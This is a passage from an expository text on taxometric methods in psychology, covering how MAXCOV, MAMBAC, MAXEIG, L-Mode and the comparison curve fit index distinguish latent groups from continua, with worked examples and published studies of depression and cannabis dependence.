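According to Ruscio and Wang, a study can miss one or more of these requirements and still be informative if its data are especially good in other ways. For example, the formulas show that raising validity from 1.25 to 1.77 doubles the height of the peak, which helps compensate for a small sample or extra nuisance covariance.

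A large sample can partly compensate for a low base rate. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, the provisional taxon was 8.1% of the sample, below the usual minimum, but still included 313 teenagers. Simulated comparison data, which copy the main features of the real sample, also help with small taxa. In *Detecting Small Taxa Using Simulated Comparison Data*, Ruscio and Marcus (2007) reanalyzed artificial data sets that other researchers had designed to be hard to interpret. Using comparison data, they correctly identified the structure as taxonic even when the base rate was very low.

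Even a very large sample cannot make up for some weaknesses in the measures. MAXEIG still needs at least three indicators, and a yes-or-no item still separates people into only two groups.

It is also not always clear whether a data set's strengths are enough. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* analyzed data on children's mental models that met most, but not all, of the requirements. It used the comparison curve fit index (CCFI), which ranges from 0 (the results match simulated dimensional data) to 1 (they match simulated taxonic data). In the first of its two samples, the CCFI was .57 for MAMBAC, .44 for MAXEIG and .62 for L-Mode. The paper treats these values as ambiguous and accepts that the unmet requirements may have affected them, so a reader can't tell whether better data would have given a clear answer.

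### Measuring validity without known groups

Researchers can't calculate validity or within-group correlations without knowing who is in the taxon, but the study is meant to find out whether a taxon exists at all. They therefore provisionally assign people to groups, based on a theory, a diagnosis or a conventional cut-off score. If none of these is available, researchers need only give Ruscio and Wang's software a guess at the base rate. If the guess is 25%, the highest-scoring quarter of the sample becomes the provisional taxon.

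The reasoning is circular because any such assignment assumes that two groups exist. The study of callous-unemotional traits put adolescents in the taxon if they reported at least two of four symptoms, the threshold in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It cautions that a dimensional result would call this assignment into question, and that researchers should then not interpret the base rate either.

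Data without any groups can pass the check. Splitting the matched continuum at the average total on the three indicators, with everyone above it assigned to the taxon, gives provisional groups that differ by 1.7 SD on each indicator. Within these groups, the indicators correlate at only .13. The same split of the two-group sample gives a difference of 2.1 SD and a correlation of −.04. Both samples comfortably meet the requirements. Passing the check means that the procedures would have a fair chance of detecting a taxon like the provisional one, but it is not evidence that one exists.

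The problem is worse when the indicators themselves determine the assignment. In *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, the provisional taxon consisted of people who scored 32 or more on the Autism Spectrum Quotient, the questionnaire whose structure the study was examining. Each answer helps decide which group a person is in, so each item will automatically separate the groups to some extent. This effect can be large when there are few items, but it is small when there are many. If a researcher split the sample at the average of the indicators' total, three unrelated indicators would each appear to have a validity of 1.04, while fifty would each appear to have a validity of 0.23.

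A diagnosis from a separate interview avoids this inflation, though it still assumes that there are two groups. How people are assigned to groups can also affect which indicators remain in the analysis. *Persistently ambiguous*, a study of suicidal ideation, began with the five items of one questionnaire and dropped two because they did not separate the extremes of the sample by at least 1.25 SD.

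### Samples with a gap in the middle

Disorders are often rare, so combining clinic patients with healthy volunteers in a compound sample is a convenient way to get enough taxon members. People with mild symptoms may then be missing, because they are not ill enough to attend the clinic and researchers may exclude them from the healthy group. Their absence leaves a gap in the middle of the continuum that can look like a boundary between two kinds of people.

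The matched continuum shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a researcher recruits people only from the lowest and highest thirds of F, the underlying continuum. People with an input score of 0 then come from both ends of F but not the middle, so their positions on F are more spread out than those of people with the same score in the full population. This raises the covariance between the two output indicators at that score from 0.50 to 0.87. Further from the center, most people with the same input score come from the same end of F, and the covariance is only 0.58 at ±1 and 0.38 at ±2. The MAXCOV curve therefore has a peak even though the construct is a continuum.

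The preliminary check would not reveal a problem. The low and high groups each make up half of the sample and differ by 1.9 SD on every indicator, and the indicators correlate at .22 within each group. Checking whether the procedures agree would help only a little. L-Mode would show two humps, with the curve about a quarter lower at the center than at the humps. Only MAMBAC would give a reason to doubt the taxon, because its values would stay close to 1.6 across the graph, forming neither a hump nor a bowl.

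This example removes the middle third completely. In practice, a clinic and a volunteer panel usually overlap somewhat, so the false peak would usually be lower. The calculation still shows that the risk of a false peak comes more from the missing people than from the use of two sources. A researcher who recruits patients and volunteers can reduce it by including people with mild and borderline symptoms.

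Sampling only from the general community avoids the gap but may produce too few taxon members. *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, which used a community sample, ran its analyses once without specifying a base rate and once with a rate of .07. At that rate, a sample needs more than 700 people to include 50 taxon members, and the rate is still below the usual minimum.

If a disorder is a taxon, a sample made up only of people with the diagnosis contains hardly any of the complement, so no procedure can find the boundary between the disorder and its absence. An analysis of the sample might still reveal a separate subtype among the patients. A reasonable compromise is to study everyone referred to a clinic, whatever their eventual diagnosis, because referrals include many people close to the diagnostic threshold.

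### Raters who expect two types

Measurement can create a pseudotaxon even in a well-chosen sample. Many studies use rating scales, and a rater who believes there are two types of people may give scores that fall into two groups. Beauchaine and Waters tested this in an experiment published in 2003.

In the experiment that Neubauer and McGrath (2004) describe in *A Taxometric Analysis of Experimenter-Induced Response Bias on Self-Report Data*, undergraduates rated graduate school admission essays on six criteria. The experimenters told some raters that the essays reflected the full range of performance in graduate school, and told others that the writers had either struggled or excelled there. McGrath, Neubauer and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional set and the structure of responses to rating scales*, add that the essays came from 75 applicants, whom the raters did not know. The experimenters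 assigned the descriptions at random and offered a financial reward to the rater who best predicted which students would succeed.

Raters who expected a full range produced dimensional ratings, while those who expected extremes produced taxonic ones. Each rater received a description at random, so the difference must have come from the descriptions. In a sense, the taxometric procedures worked, because the ratings did fall into two groups, but the raters' expectations had created those groups. Beauchaine and Waters advised researchers not to rely on rating scales alone.

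It was less clear whether the same thing happens when people rate themselves. Neubauer and McGrath gave four personality questionnaires to 115 students. They told about half of them that most people score either very high or very low, and the rest that people get a wide range of scores. Both groups' answers looked dimensional, but neither group had more than 61 people, and Neubauer and McGrath considered the sample too small for firm conclusions.

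McGrath and colleagues then ran a larger version with 608 students. Each student completed five questionnaires twice, once about themselves and once about someone they knew well. The message about two groups or a wide range appeared 11 times in the instructions. For self-ratings, the average CCFI across four procedures was .38 after the message about two groups and .33 after the message about a wide range. For ratings of another person, it was about .41 after either message. The highest single value was .58, from MAMBAC, for ratings of another person after the message about two groups, but MAXCOV gave .31 for the same ratings.

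These results are reassuring about ordinary self-report questionnaires, with some reservations. McGrath and colleagues did not check whether the students had taken in the message. They also changed several conditions at once. Their students rated only two people, both of whom they knew, and had no money at stake, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which change made the difference. McGrath and colleagues remained concerned about raters who have something to gain, especially when one judge rates many people. A clinician who rates every patient in a study, and who already believes that the disorder is a distinct illness, is more like the essay raters than the students who described themselves.

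### Single items, summed scales and duplicates

An input indicator has to rank people, and a yes-or-no item does so only crudely. It divides the sample into two blocks, and the order of people within each block is arbitrary. Most of the fifty windows would then contain only people who gave the same answer, so any differences between windows from the same block would be due to chance. Ruscio and Wang's software re-sorts tied scores at least ten times and averages the results, which reduces the influence of any one arbitrary order but cannot recover distinctions the item never measured. An indicator with four ordered values is better, although it still provides only three meaningful places to cut.

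Adding items together gives a finer ranking and usually raises validity. Suppose 70% of the taxon and 30% of the complement answer yes to each item. One such item has a validity of only 0.87. If the items are independent within the groups, the sum of four has five possible values and a validity of 1.75. A researcher with twelve of these items could therefore combine them into three indicators that meet the requirements, although no single item does. If the items correlate at .30 within the groups, the validity of a four-item sum drops to 1.27, which is barely enough.

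*Pothead or pot smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence, had only seven diagnostic criteria, each either present or absent. For MAXEIG, it sorted people by the sum of five criteria and used the other two as output indicators. This works because, as Meehl had noted, only the input indicator has to be graded. Summing five criteria gives six possible values, from 0 to 5, without new measurements.

Summing items leaves fewer indicators to compare with one another. A researcher who adds every item into a single total has no indicator left to use as an output. Sums of rare symptoms also tend to be skewed, which can distort the curves.

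Items with nearly the same meaning cause trouble when a researcher treats them as separate indicators. Suppose a depression questionnaire has one item about feeling sad and another about feeling down. Each has a validity of 1.25, and the two correlate at .80 within each group. As output indicators, they would have a nuisance covariance of 0.80, about twice the 0.39 that two equal-sized groups could add at the peak. Combining them into one indicator is safer because their overlap then no longer adds to the covariance between indicators. However, the combined indicator has a validity of only 1.32, so the second item adds very little.

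A very high correlation in the full sample can reveal this kind of overlap before anyone assigns people to groups. In McGrath and colleagues' study, the self-efficacy and self-esteem scales correlated at .83 when students rated another person after the message about a wide range. If two indicators are equally valid and are independent within each of two groups, the groups must be at least 4.4 SD apart to produce a correlation that high. Psychological measures rarely separate groups so widely, so most of that correlation would probably come from overlap between the scales, even if a taxon existed.

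### A checklist for judging a published study

Ruscio, Haslam and Ruscio (2006), in *Introduction to the Taxometric Method*, provide a checklist of conceptual and methodological issues for researchers. Someone reading a published study can begin with a few questions about the people and the measures:

- Did the researchers recruit people across the whole range of severity, or did they leave out mild cases?
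- How many people are in the provisional taxon, and what share of the sample are they?
- Did the provisional groups come from separate information, such as an interview, or from the same scores that the study analyzed?
- Does the study report validity and within-group correlations for each indicator? An acceptable average can conceal one very weak indicator or one pair of near-duplicates.
- How many different values can the input indicator take, and how many people share each value?
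- Who gave the ratings, how many people did each rater judge, and did the raters have reason to expect two types?
- If the data miss a requirement, which specific strength is supposed to make up for it?

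## Judging the curves against simulated data

Requiring several procedures to agree does not help when something in the data distorts all their curves in the same way. Skewed scores can do this. When students fill in a depression questionnaire, for example, most report few symptoms, so their scores bunch up near zero and a few trail off to the right. Even if depression is a continuum, such scores can produce curves that rise at the right-hand end, as a small taxon does.

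### How skew imitates a small taxon

The matched continuum from the earlier examples shows the effect. Suppose a researcher replaces every score s with e^(s/4), which stretches out the high scores and squeezes the low ones together, and then rescales each indicator to its original variance of 2. The scores now have a skewness of about 1.1, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. Nobody's rank on any indicator changes, and there are still no groups. The correlations fall only from .50 to .48, but the curves change much more.

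| Input score before the stretching | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV, normal scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MAXCOV, skewed scores | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| MAMBAC, normal scores | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| MAMBAC, skewed scores | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.57 |

The previously flat MAXCOV curve now rises steadily because low scorers are all near the minimum on every indicator, where scores have little room to vary together, while high scorers differ widely. The bowl-shaped MAMBAC curve is now much higher at its right end than at its left.

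A taxon that makes up 10% of the sample also gives curves that rise to the right, because its peak is so close to the edge of the graph. A researcher who compared the skewed curves with textbook curves for normal data would see neither a flat line nor an even bowl, and could easily conclude that there was a small taxon, especially because the two procedures would seem to agree.

### Six items from a depression questionnaire

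In 2003, Beach and Amir analyzed college students' answers to six items, mostly about bodily symptoms, from the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a self-report questionnaire. The researchers concluded that they had found a small taxon of people with "involuntary defeat syndrome", a depressive state with mainly bodily symptoms.

A larger study had suggested the opposite a year earlier. Ruscio and Ruscio (2002), in *The latent structure of analogue depression*, applied three taxometric procedures to the BDI answers of 2,260 college students. They chose the ten items that best distinguished high scorers from low scorers, which should have favored a taxon, but the results looked dimensional. Because the scores were very skewed, they interpreted their results using curves from simulated data sets with the same properties as the real one, rather than textbook curves.

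Ruscio, Ruscio and Keane (2004), in *Using Taxometric Analysis to Distinguish a Small Latent Taxon*, applied this approach to Beach and Amir's result. They first repeated the original analysis and got virtually identical curves, so the calculations were not in dispute. They then simulated taxonic and dimensional data with the same correlations and skewed distributions as the six BDI items. The real curves were more like the dimensional ones. They also analyzed a clinical sample in which the indicators were not skewed, and those results looked dimensional too.

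FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Is depression taxonic, dimensional, or both?*, lists the 2004 paper as a failed replication of Beach and Amir. The label is a little misleading, because the curves replicated almost perfectly and only the conclusion differed.

Beach and Amir replied in *Self-Reported Depression Is Taxonic* (2006), applying the new simulation method to their own 2003 data. They compared the real MAXEIG and MAMBAC curves with both kinds of simulated curve and again concluded that there was a taxon, though with a base rate of .06, lower than they had first reported. They therefore advised researchers who use the BDI to form groups to set a high cut-off, above 21 points. Both sides now accepted simulated data as the standard of comparison, but they still disagreed about which simulation the curves resembled.

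Beach, Amir and a colleague also warned in 2005 that the simulated data could themselves lead to wrong conclusions. Ruscio and Marcus replied in *Detecting Small Taxa Using Simulated Comparison Data*, where they defended the comparison data and recommended the inchworm consistency test for separating small taxa from skewed continua. In this test, the researcher repeats MAXCOV or MAXEIG with more and narrower windows each time and watches the right-hand end of the curve.

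For a 10% taxon with the indicator validity of 2 from the earlier examples, the covariance across ten windows is highest in the last one, at 0.95, so the curve never turns down. With fifty windows, each containing 2% of the sample, the last three values are 0.97, 0.76 and 0.31, and the peak becomes visible. The curve for the skewed continuum keeps rising no matter how narrow the windows are. But windows as narrow as 2% are unreliable in a sample of 600, so the test works best in large samples.

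### How to make the comparison data

Comparison data sets match the real sample in size, number of indicators, score distributions and correlations, and differ from one another only in latent structure. Researchers now usually create them with RTaxometrics, a free package for the R statistical language that Ruscio and Wang released in 2017. It replaced an older set of programs by Ruscio, which researchers had used in all 37 taxometric studies from 2011 to 2016 that Ruscio and Wang found.

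To make a dimensional population, the software first simulates the scores of 100,000 people with a factor model, in which positions on one or more continua account for the correlations between indicators. These scores are normally distributed, so the software replaces them with scores drawn from the real sample. On each indicator, the simulated person with the highest score receives the highest drawn score, the next person receives the next highest, and so on. This gives the simulated scores the same skew as the real ones but slightly alters their correlations. The software measures how far these correlations are from the real ones, adjusts the factor model to compensate, and repeats the process until they match as closely as possible.

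To make a taxonic population, the software starts from the researcher's provisional assignment of people to the taxon and the complement. It then simulates the two groups separately, each with its own distributions and correlations, and combines them in the right proportions.

From each population, the software draws 100 random samples of the same size as the real sample and runs every procedure on each, with the same cuts and windows as for the real data. It plots the real curve twice, once over the taxonic results and once over the dimensional results. A gray band shows the middle half of the simulated values at each point, and thin lines show the lowest and highest. The researcher can see the typical curve for each structure and how much it varies by chance.

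Comparing the real curve with simulated ones deals with skew because the scores in both simulated populations are equally skewed. If skew makes the curve climb, it does so in the dimensional simulations too, so a climb is evidence for a taxon only if it resembles the climb in the taxonic simulations. The older standard, Meehl and Yonce's printed curves, could not provide this comparison because the curves came from normally distributed data and from a single way of running each procedure.

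### The comparison curve fit index

Beach and Amir's dispute with Ruscio and his colleagues shows that people can look at the same three curves and disagree about which two are closer. In 2007, Ruscio and two colleagues introduced the CCFI to settle such cases.

The calculation starts with the misfit between the real curve and the average dimensional curve. At each point along the graph, the researcher takes the difference between the two curves and squares it. The misfit is the square root of the average of these squares. The same calculation gives the misfit to the average taxonic curve. The index is then:

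CCFI = misfit to the dimensional curve ÷ (misfit to the dimensional curve + misfit to the taxonic curve)

The CCFI is 0 if the real curve coincides with the simulated dimensional curve, 1 if it coincides with the simulated taxonic curve, and .50 if it is equally far from both.

Denson and Earleywine's study of 1,474 cannabis users, *Pothead or pot smoker?*, came out a year before the index, but the published misfits are enough to calculate it. The average MAMBAC curve had a misfit of .08 to the dimensional simulations and .12 to the taxonic ones, so the CCFI is .08 ÷ (.08 + .12) = .40. For MAXEIG, the misfits were .019 and .058, which give a CCFI of .25. Denson and Earleywine reached a similar view by eye, concluding that cannabis dependence is dimensional but acknowledging that the MAMBAC curve was only slightly closer to the dimensional simulations.

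A CCFI can be turned back into a ratio of misfits. A value of .60 means that the dimensional misfit is 1.5 times the taxonic one, and a value of .90 means that it is nine times as large. Because the CCFI depends only on this ratio, a dimensional misfit of .8 and a taxonic misfit of 1.2 would give the same .40 as Denson and Earleywine's, although neither simulation would resemble the data. It is therefore worth looking at the graphs as well, since the true structure may be neither of the two simulated ones.

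### From many curves to one number

Most procedures produce a panel of curves. A researcher could calculate a CCFI for each curve and average the results, or average the curves and calculate a single CCFI. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, tried both on 10,000 artificial samples, half of them taxonic and half dimensional. They counted a result as correct if the CCFI was on the right side of .50. For MAMBAC with every pairing of indicators, averaging the curves first classified 94.4% of samples correctly, compared with 83.0% when they averaged the CCFIs. In the other versions of MAMBAC and MAXEIG they tried, the difference was smaller or absent, but averaging the CCFIs was never better.

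Random error probably explains part of this difference. It increases both misfits and so pulls the CCFI toward .50. Suppose a curve without random error would have misfits of .04 and .12, for a CCFI of .25. If random error scatters its points with a standard deviation of .10, the misfits become about .11 and .16, and the CCFI rises to .41. Averaging the curves before calculating the CCFI removes much of this error, but averaging the CCFIs leaves the pull toward .50 in each one.

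Ruscio and colleagues also examined whether the CCFIs of individual curves could help researchers find and drop weak indicators. In 5,000 samples, they halved the validity of two indicators. Dropping these two raised accuracy for taxonic samples from 94.9% to 98.5% but lowered it for dimensional samples from 92.7% to 87.0%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, even though the researchers knew which indicators were weak. Removing weak indicators can therefore make a continuum look more like two groups, but they still advise checking validity before the analysis and removing indicators that fall well short.

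The next step is to average the CCFIs from different procedures. In *Comparing the relative fit of categorical and dimensional latent variable models* (2010), Ruscio, Walters and colleagues compared several ways of checking whether procedures agree and found that interpreting their mean CCFI worked best. This gave researchers a definite rule for applying Meehl's demand for consistency. The average should include only one of MAXCOV and MAXEIG, because their CCFIs correlated at .999 across the simulated samples.

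### Ambiguous values

A CCFI close to .50 is weak evidence either way, so researchers usually treat a band of values around .50 as ambiguous, from .45 to .55 or from .40 to .60. The larger misfit is at most about 1.2 times the smaller one in the narrower band and at most 1.5 times in the wider band. The wider band prevents more mistakes but leaves more studies without a conclusion.

To estimate how much the CCFI varies by chance, Ruscio and colleagues repeatedly resampled 1,000 artificial data sets. The average standard error was .064 for MAMBAC, .061 for MAXEIG, .052 for L-Mode and .044 for the mean of all three. The difference between a mean CCFI of .42 in one study and .47 in another is therefore well within sampling error, although only the second would count as ambiguous under the narrower band.

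The 2017 simulations compared fixed bands with bands whose width depends on the particular study's standard error, as in a confidence interval. For the same share of ambiguous results, fixed bands were at least as accurate, and they were more accurate in 10,000 samples with much less favorable data.

### What 99.4% accuracy assumes

The best-known evidence for the CCFI comes from the 2010 study, which used 100,000 artificial samples. The researchers classified 98.0% of the samples correctly by whether the mean CCFI was above or below .50. When they set aside the 5.2% of samples with values from .45 to .55, they classified 99.4% of the rest correctly.

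Those samples had between 300 and 1,000 people and between three and eight indicators. In the taxonic samples, the base rate was .10 to .50, indicator validity was 1.25 to 2.00, and correlations within the groups were at most .30. These ranges nearly match the usual requirements for taxometric data. Some samples were difficult because they had severe skew or groups that differed up to fourfold in variance. However, the figure is of little use for judging a study with a 5% taxon or with indicators whose validity is 0.8.

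The researchers also made the test samples and the comparison data with the same two models and the same technique for reproducing skewed scores. Every test sample therefore closely matched one of the two simulations it was compared with, which may not be true of real data.

Finally, half of the samples were taxonic. If taxa are rare, a larger share of taxonic results will be wrong. If 500 of 10,000 constructs were taxonic and the method erred on 0.6% of each kind, it would correctly identify 497 taxa and mistake 57 continua for taxa, so about one taxonic result in ten would be false. At the 98.0% accuracy the researchers achieved without an ambiguous band, more than one in four would be false.

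Researchers who use the index still choose the sample, the indicators and the provisional groups, and decide which analyses to report. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the index reduces the risk that researchers will see what they hope to see, but does not eliminate it.

### CCFI profiles

A CCFI profile is useful when researchers have no good basis for a provisional assignment. The software tries 39 base rates, from .025 to .975 in steps of .025. For each one, it assigns that proportion of the highest scorers to the taxon, simulates a taxonic population and calculates a CCFI. The profile plots these 39 values against the base rate.

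If a taxon exists, the CCFI should be highest when the simulated base rate is close to the real one. The software smooths the profile and estimates the base rate from the position of its peak. It then calculates an overall CCFI as a weighted average of the 39 values, with weights that are highest at the estimated base rate and decline linearly on both sides. If the estimate is .25, the value at .25 has full weight, and the values at .125 and .625 each have half weight.

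Ruscio and colleagues tested profiles on the same 100,000 samples. The weighted average, applied to the mean of the three procedures, classified 98.2% of samples correctly. After they set aside the 5.7% with values from .45 to .55, accuracy was 99.5%. These figures are only slightly better than those for the ordinary mean CCFI. Even a single value picked at random from the mean profile gave the correct classification 97.0% of the time. A wrong guess about the base rate therefore reduces the accuracy of the choice between taxonic and dimensional structure only slightly.

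Profiles are more useful for estimating how large a taxon is. Skew and other features of the data can bias the standard base rate formulas. In the 50,000 taxonic samples, the MAMBAC formula's estimates were much too high, while those from the mean profile had a median error of .017.

Profiles take a lot of computing time and are not always the better choice. If a disorder has established diagnostic criteria, Ruscio and colleagues recommend using those to assign people to groups. The people who meet the criteria may not be the highest scorers, in which case none of the 39 simulated populations would represent the proposed taxon well.

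### Four data sets with a known answer

Ruscio and Wang demonstrate the software on four artificial data sets, each with four indicators. Two contain a taxon with a base rate of .25, and two come from a continuum. In each pair, one data set is nearly ideal and the other has some of the faults of real data. The table shows the CCFIs.

| Data set | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
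| Ideal groups | .932 | .876 | .871 | .893 |
| Difficult groups, true membership known | .778 | .755 | .708 | .747 |
| Difficult groups, membership guessed | .835 | .649 | .743 | .742 |
| Ideal continuum | .391 | .326 | .201 | .306 |
| Difficult continuum | .409 | .273 | .310 | .330 |

All the means are on the correct side of .50 and outside even the wider ambiguous band. Because the four examples were chosen for teaching, we can't use them to estimate how often the method works, but they show which parts of the output deserve trust.

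**Ideal groups.** This sample has 600 people, 150 of them in the taxon. The indicators have an average validity of 1.93 and are almost uncorrelated within the groups. The MAMBAC and MAXEIG curves have clear peaks. The mean CCFI is .893, so the sample's curves are roughly eight times as far from the dimensional simulations as from the taxonic ones.

The base rate estimates were much worse because of a search setting. By default, the software takes the highest point above a factor score of 0.001 as L-Mode's right-hand hump. The taxon's hump, near 2, was easy to see but low, because the taxon made up only a quarter of the sample. The curve was higher just to the right of zero, on the edge of the complement's much larger hump, so the software picked a point there instead. In ideal data of this kind, the curve is almost twice as high at 0 as at the taxon's hump.

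The software therefore recorded a hump at almost zero, which the formula converts into a base rate of 1, as if everyone belonged to the taxon. The left-hand hump gave .177, so L-Mode's average was .588, and the average over all three procedures was .428. Ruscio and Wang noticed the mistake on the graph and set the software to start its search at 1. The right-hand hump then gave .341, L-Mode's average fell to .259, and the overall average fell to .318. The CCFI did not change, because it compares whole curves and does not use the humps' positions. If two L-Mode estimates disagree badly, a reader should therefore check the graph before taking the disagreement as evidence of a continuum.

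The CCFI profile improved the base rate estimate further, to .271. Its overall CCFI was .724, well below the .893 from the first analysis. Ruscio and Wang regard .893 as unrealistically good because in that analysis they had given the software the true membership of every simulated person, which no researcher would have. For the profile, the software had to assign people to groups by their scores, and it misclassified some of them.

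**Difficult groups.** This sample has only 350 people, 88 of them in the taxon. Scores are skewed and take only six values. Within the groups, the indicators correlate at about .26 on average, but some correlations are above .30, and the software printed a warning about these when Ruscio and Wang supplied the true membership.

To imitate a real study, they then pretended not to know who was in the taxon and guessed a base rate of .30. Because of tied scores, the software put 111 people (32%) into the provisional taxon. Average validity rose from 1.82 to 2.20, the average correlations within the groups dropped to .05 in the taxon and .11 in the complement, and the warnings disappeared. Assigning people by their own scores had inflated the validities and concealed the nuisance covariance.

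The guess barely changed the mean CCFI, which was .742 instead of .747. The CCFIs for the individual procedures changed more. MAXEIG's fell from .755 to .649 and MAMBAC's rose from .778 to .835, but these changes largely canceled out in the mean.

The three procedures overestimated the base rate. With guessed membership, their estimates averaged .405 when the true rate was .25. In a sample of 350, that means a taxon of about 142 people instead of 88. Supplying the true membership did not help, since the average was then .408. Using the profile reduced the estimate to .335, or about 117 people, which is still a third too many. Researchers who used such an estimate to set a diagnostic cut-off would put many people on the wrong side of it, even if they were right that a taxon exists.

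The profile's overall CCFI was .635, which still supported groups, but the MAXEIG profile gave only .541. A researcher who had run only MAXEIG would have had to call the result ambiguous.

**Ideal continuum.** This sample has 600 people with normally distributed scores. The MAMBAC and MAXEIG curves have no peaks, the L-Mode curve has one hump, and the mean CCFI is .306. The profile has an overall value of .378 and peaks at .975, the highest base rate tested, so it does not indicate a plausible taxon size.

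The base rate formulas still gave similar estimates, .607 for MAMBAC and .581 for MAXEIG, even though no group exists. The software prints a note with every analysis that there is no evidence-based way to use base rate estimates to decide between groups and a continuum. Denson and Earleywine had followed the older practice of counting widely varying estimates as evidence for a dimension. They reached the same conclusion from the misfits, but a researcher who relied on the agreement between MAMBAC and MAXEIG in this sample would have wrongly concluded that there was a group.

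The difficult continuum sample also has 600 people, but its scores have a skewness of about 1 and take only six values. It passed the preliminary check easily. With the top quarter as a provisional taxon, average validity was 1.72, and the correlations within the groups were low.

None of the curves looked like a textbook example. The MAMBAC curve was wavy, with neither a clear peak nor a bowl shape. The MAXEIG curve was bumpy where it should have been flat, and the L-Mode curve had one main hump with lumps on it. The many tied scores contribute to such irregularities. A researcher who expected a taxon could have taken a bump in the MAXEIG curve for a peak, or a lump in the L-Mode curve for a second hump, while another researcher could have dismissed both as noise. Comparing the curves with textbook examples would not have settled which of them was right.

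The dimensional comparison data had the same six values and the same skew. The real curves were about twice as close to the dimensional data as to the taxonic data, giving a mean CCFI of .330. MAMBAC alone gave .409, which is in the wider ambiguous band, so here too the three procedures together gave a clearer result than one of them did alone.

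## What a choice between two models leaves out

Each of Ruscio and Wang's four artificial samples came from one of the two models that the CCFI compares. Data on real symptoms may come from neither model, and the CCFI would still give a value.

### Three groups, and groups with a continuum inside them

In all five samples below, every pair of indicators correlates at .50, so the samples cannot be distinguished by their correlations. The middle columns show the MAXCOV covariance at different scores on the input indicator. The last column shows the CCFI these values would give if the first and last rows were the comparison data.

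| Latent structure | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Three groups | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.23 | .54 |
| Continuum, people evenly spread | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.31 | .39 |
| Two groups, each with a continuum inside | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | .14 |
| Continuum, people normally distributed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | .00 |

Three equal-sized groups that average −1.22, 0 and +1.22 on every indicator produce a covariance curve with one low, broad peak, and the CCFI is ambiguous. The curve has two peaks only if neighboring groups are more than about 1.7 standard deviations (SD) apart. Even at 2 SD, the covariance drops only from 1.07 at the peaks to 0.85 between them. With 60 people per window, each point has a standard error of 0.25 to 0.30, so sampling error would hide the dip. The CCFI's accuracy figures come from 100,000 simulated samples that contained either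 two groups or none, so they do not apply to three.

In the fourth row, F (the underlying continuum) varies within groups as well as between them. The groups' means on F are 2 SD apart, just close enough for the two normal curves to merge into one flat-topped hump. MAXCOV gives an almost flat line even though there are two groups.

The taxonic model allows for dimensional variation within groups. Ruscio defines it as a separation between two groups within which the measures may still correlate along one or more dimensions. Hidegkuti and De Boeck quote Waller and Meehl's 1998 remark that the real choice is between "taxonic-dimensional" and "dimensional only". They also quote Meehl's earlier comment that "taxonicity itself is not taxonic", meaning that a structure can be more or less categorical.

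### A continuum with a threshold

A dimensional result does not rule out a cut-off with practical importance, because a disorder could vary by degree but have effects that begin abruptly. For example, people might lose their jobs only when their depression passes a certain level. If employment is not one of the indicators, this threshold does not affect the curves, and a continuum with normally distributed scores still gives a flat MAXCOV line.

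The curves do change if the symptoms jump at the threshold. Suppose F is normally distributed, but each indicator averages −1 for everyone below the midpoint of F and +1 for everyone above it, with the usual error added. The scores are then exactly those of the matched two-group sample, so every taxometric procedure would indicate a taxon even though the cause varies continuously.

### Symptoms that cause one another

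Symptoms may also occur together without a latent variable. Insomnia can cause fatigue, fatigue can lower a person's mood, and low mood can make sleep worse. Network models represent these influences directly.

A modest increase in how strongly symptoms affect each other can change the distribution of symptom counts from one peak to two. Suppose ten yes-or-no symptoms are each present in half of the population, and having any one of them multiplies the odds of each of the others by 1.22. Most people then have close to five symptoms. About 18% have exactly five, and fewer than 1% have none. If the multiplier is 1.82 instead, 20% of people have no symptoms, 20% have all ten, and only 3% have exactly five.

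The MAXCOV curve changes too. Suppose a researcher groups people by how many of eight symptoms they have and calculates the covariance of the other two symptoms within each group. In the weaker network, the covariance is 28% lower among people with all eight symptoms than among people with four. In the stronger network, it is 92% lower, which looks very much like a taxon. Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether a network or a latent variable produced the answers, because a latent variable with a suitable distribution would produce the same ones.

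### Peaks without groups

Maraun and colleagues have raised mathematical objections to MAXCOV. The basic difficulty is that Meehl's formula shows only that two groups with independent indicators produce a peak. To infer groups from a peak, a researcher also has to assume that no continuum would produce one.

The third row of the table contradicts that assumption. It has no groups, but people are spread evenly along F instead of concentrated in the middle. Someone with an average input score could be almost anywhere near the center of F, while someone with an extreme score must be near one end, where there is less room to vary. This produces a peak almost as high as that of the three groups. The flat line in the last row depends on both the absence of groups and a normal distribution.

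Yes-or-no output indicators can also produce a peak. If a researcher takes the normal continuum and records only whether each output score is above or below 0, the covariance is .054 at the center, .047 at ±1 and .030 at ±2. Near the ends, most people give the same answer, so the answers can covary only slightly. Two groups scored the same way would give .117, .049 and .008, a much sharper peak.

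Simulated comparison data largely answer this objection. Researchers who give the simulated continuum the same yes-or-no scoring will get the same low peak, so they will not mistake it for evidence of a taxon. Simulated data answer the objection less fully for the evenly spread continuum. The software copies each indicator's distribution, but its dimensional model starts from a normally distributed F, so it may reproduce only part of the peak.

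### Latent class analysis and factor mixture models

The main alternative to taxometrics is to write down several complete models and compare how well they fit. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* distinguishes such methods, which estimate a model's parameters, from taxometrics, which detects the type of structure. It recommends using both.

Latent class analysis assumes that people belong to a number of classes and that the indicators are independent within each class. Researchers fit models with one class, two classes, three classes and so on. Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so they often choose by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes complexity:

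BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(sample size)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the model, and analysts choose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Akaike's information criterion (AIC) works the same way but adds a penalty of only 2 points per parameter, compared with about 6 for the BIC in a sample of 400.

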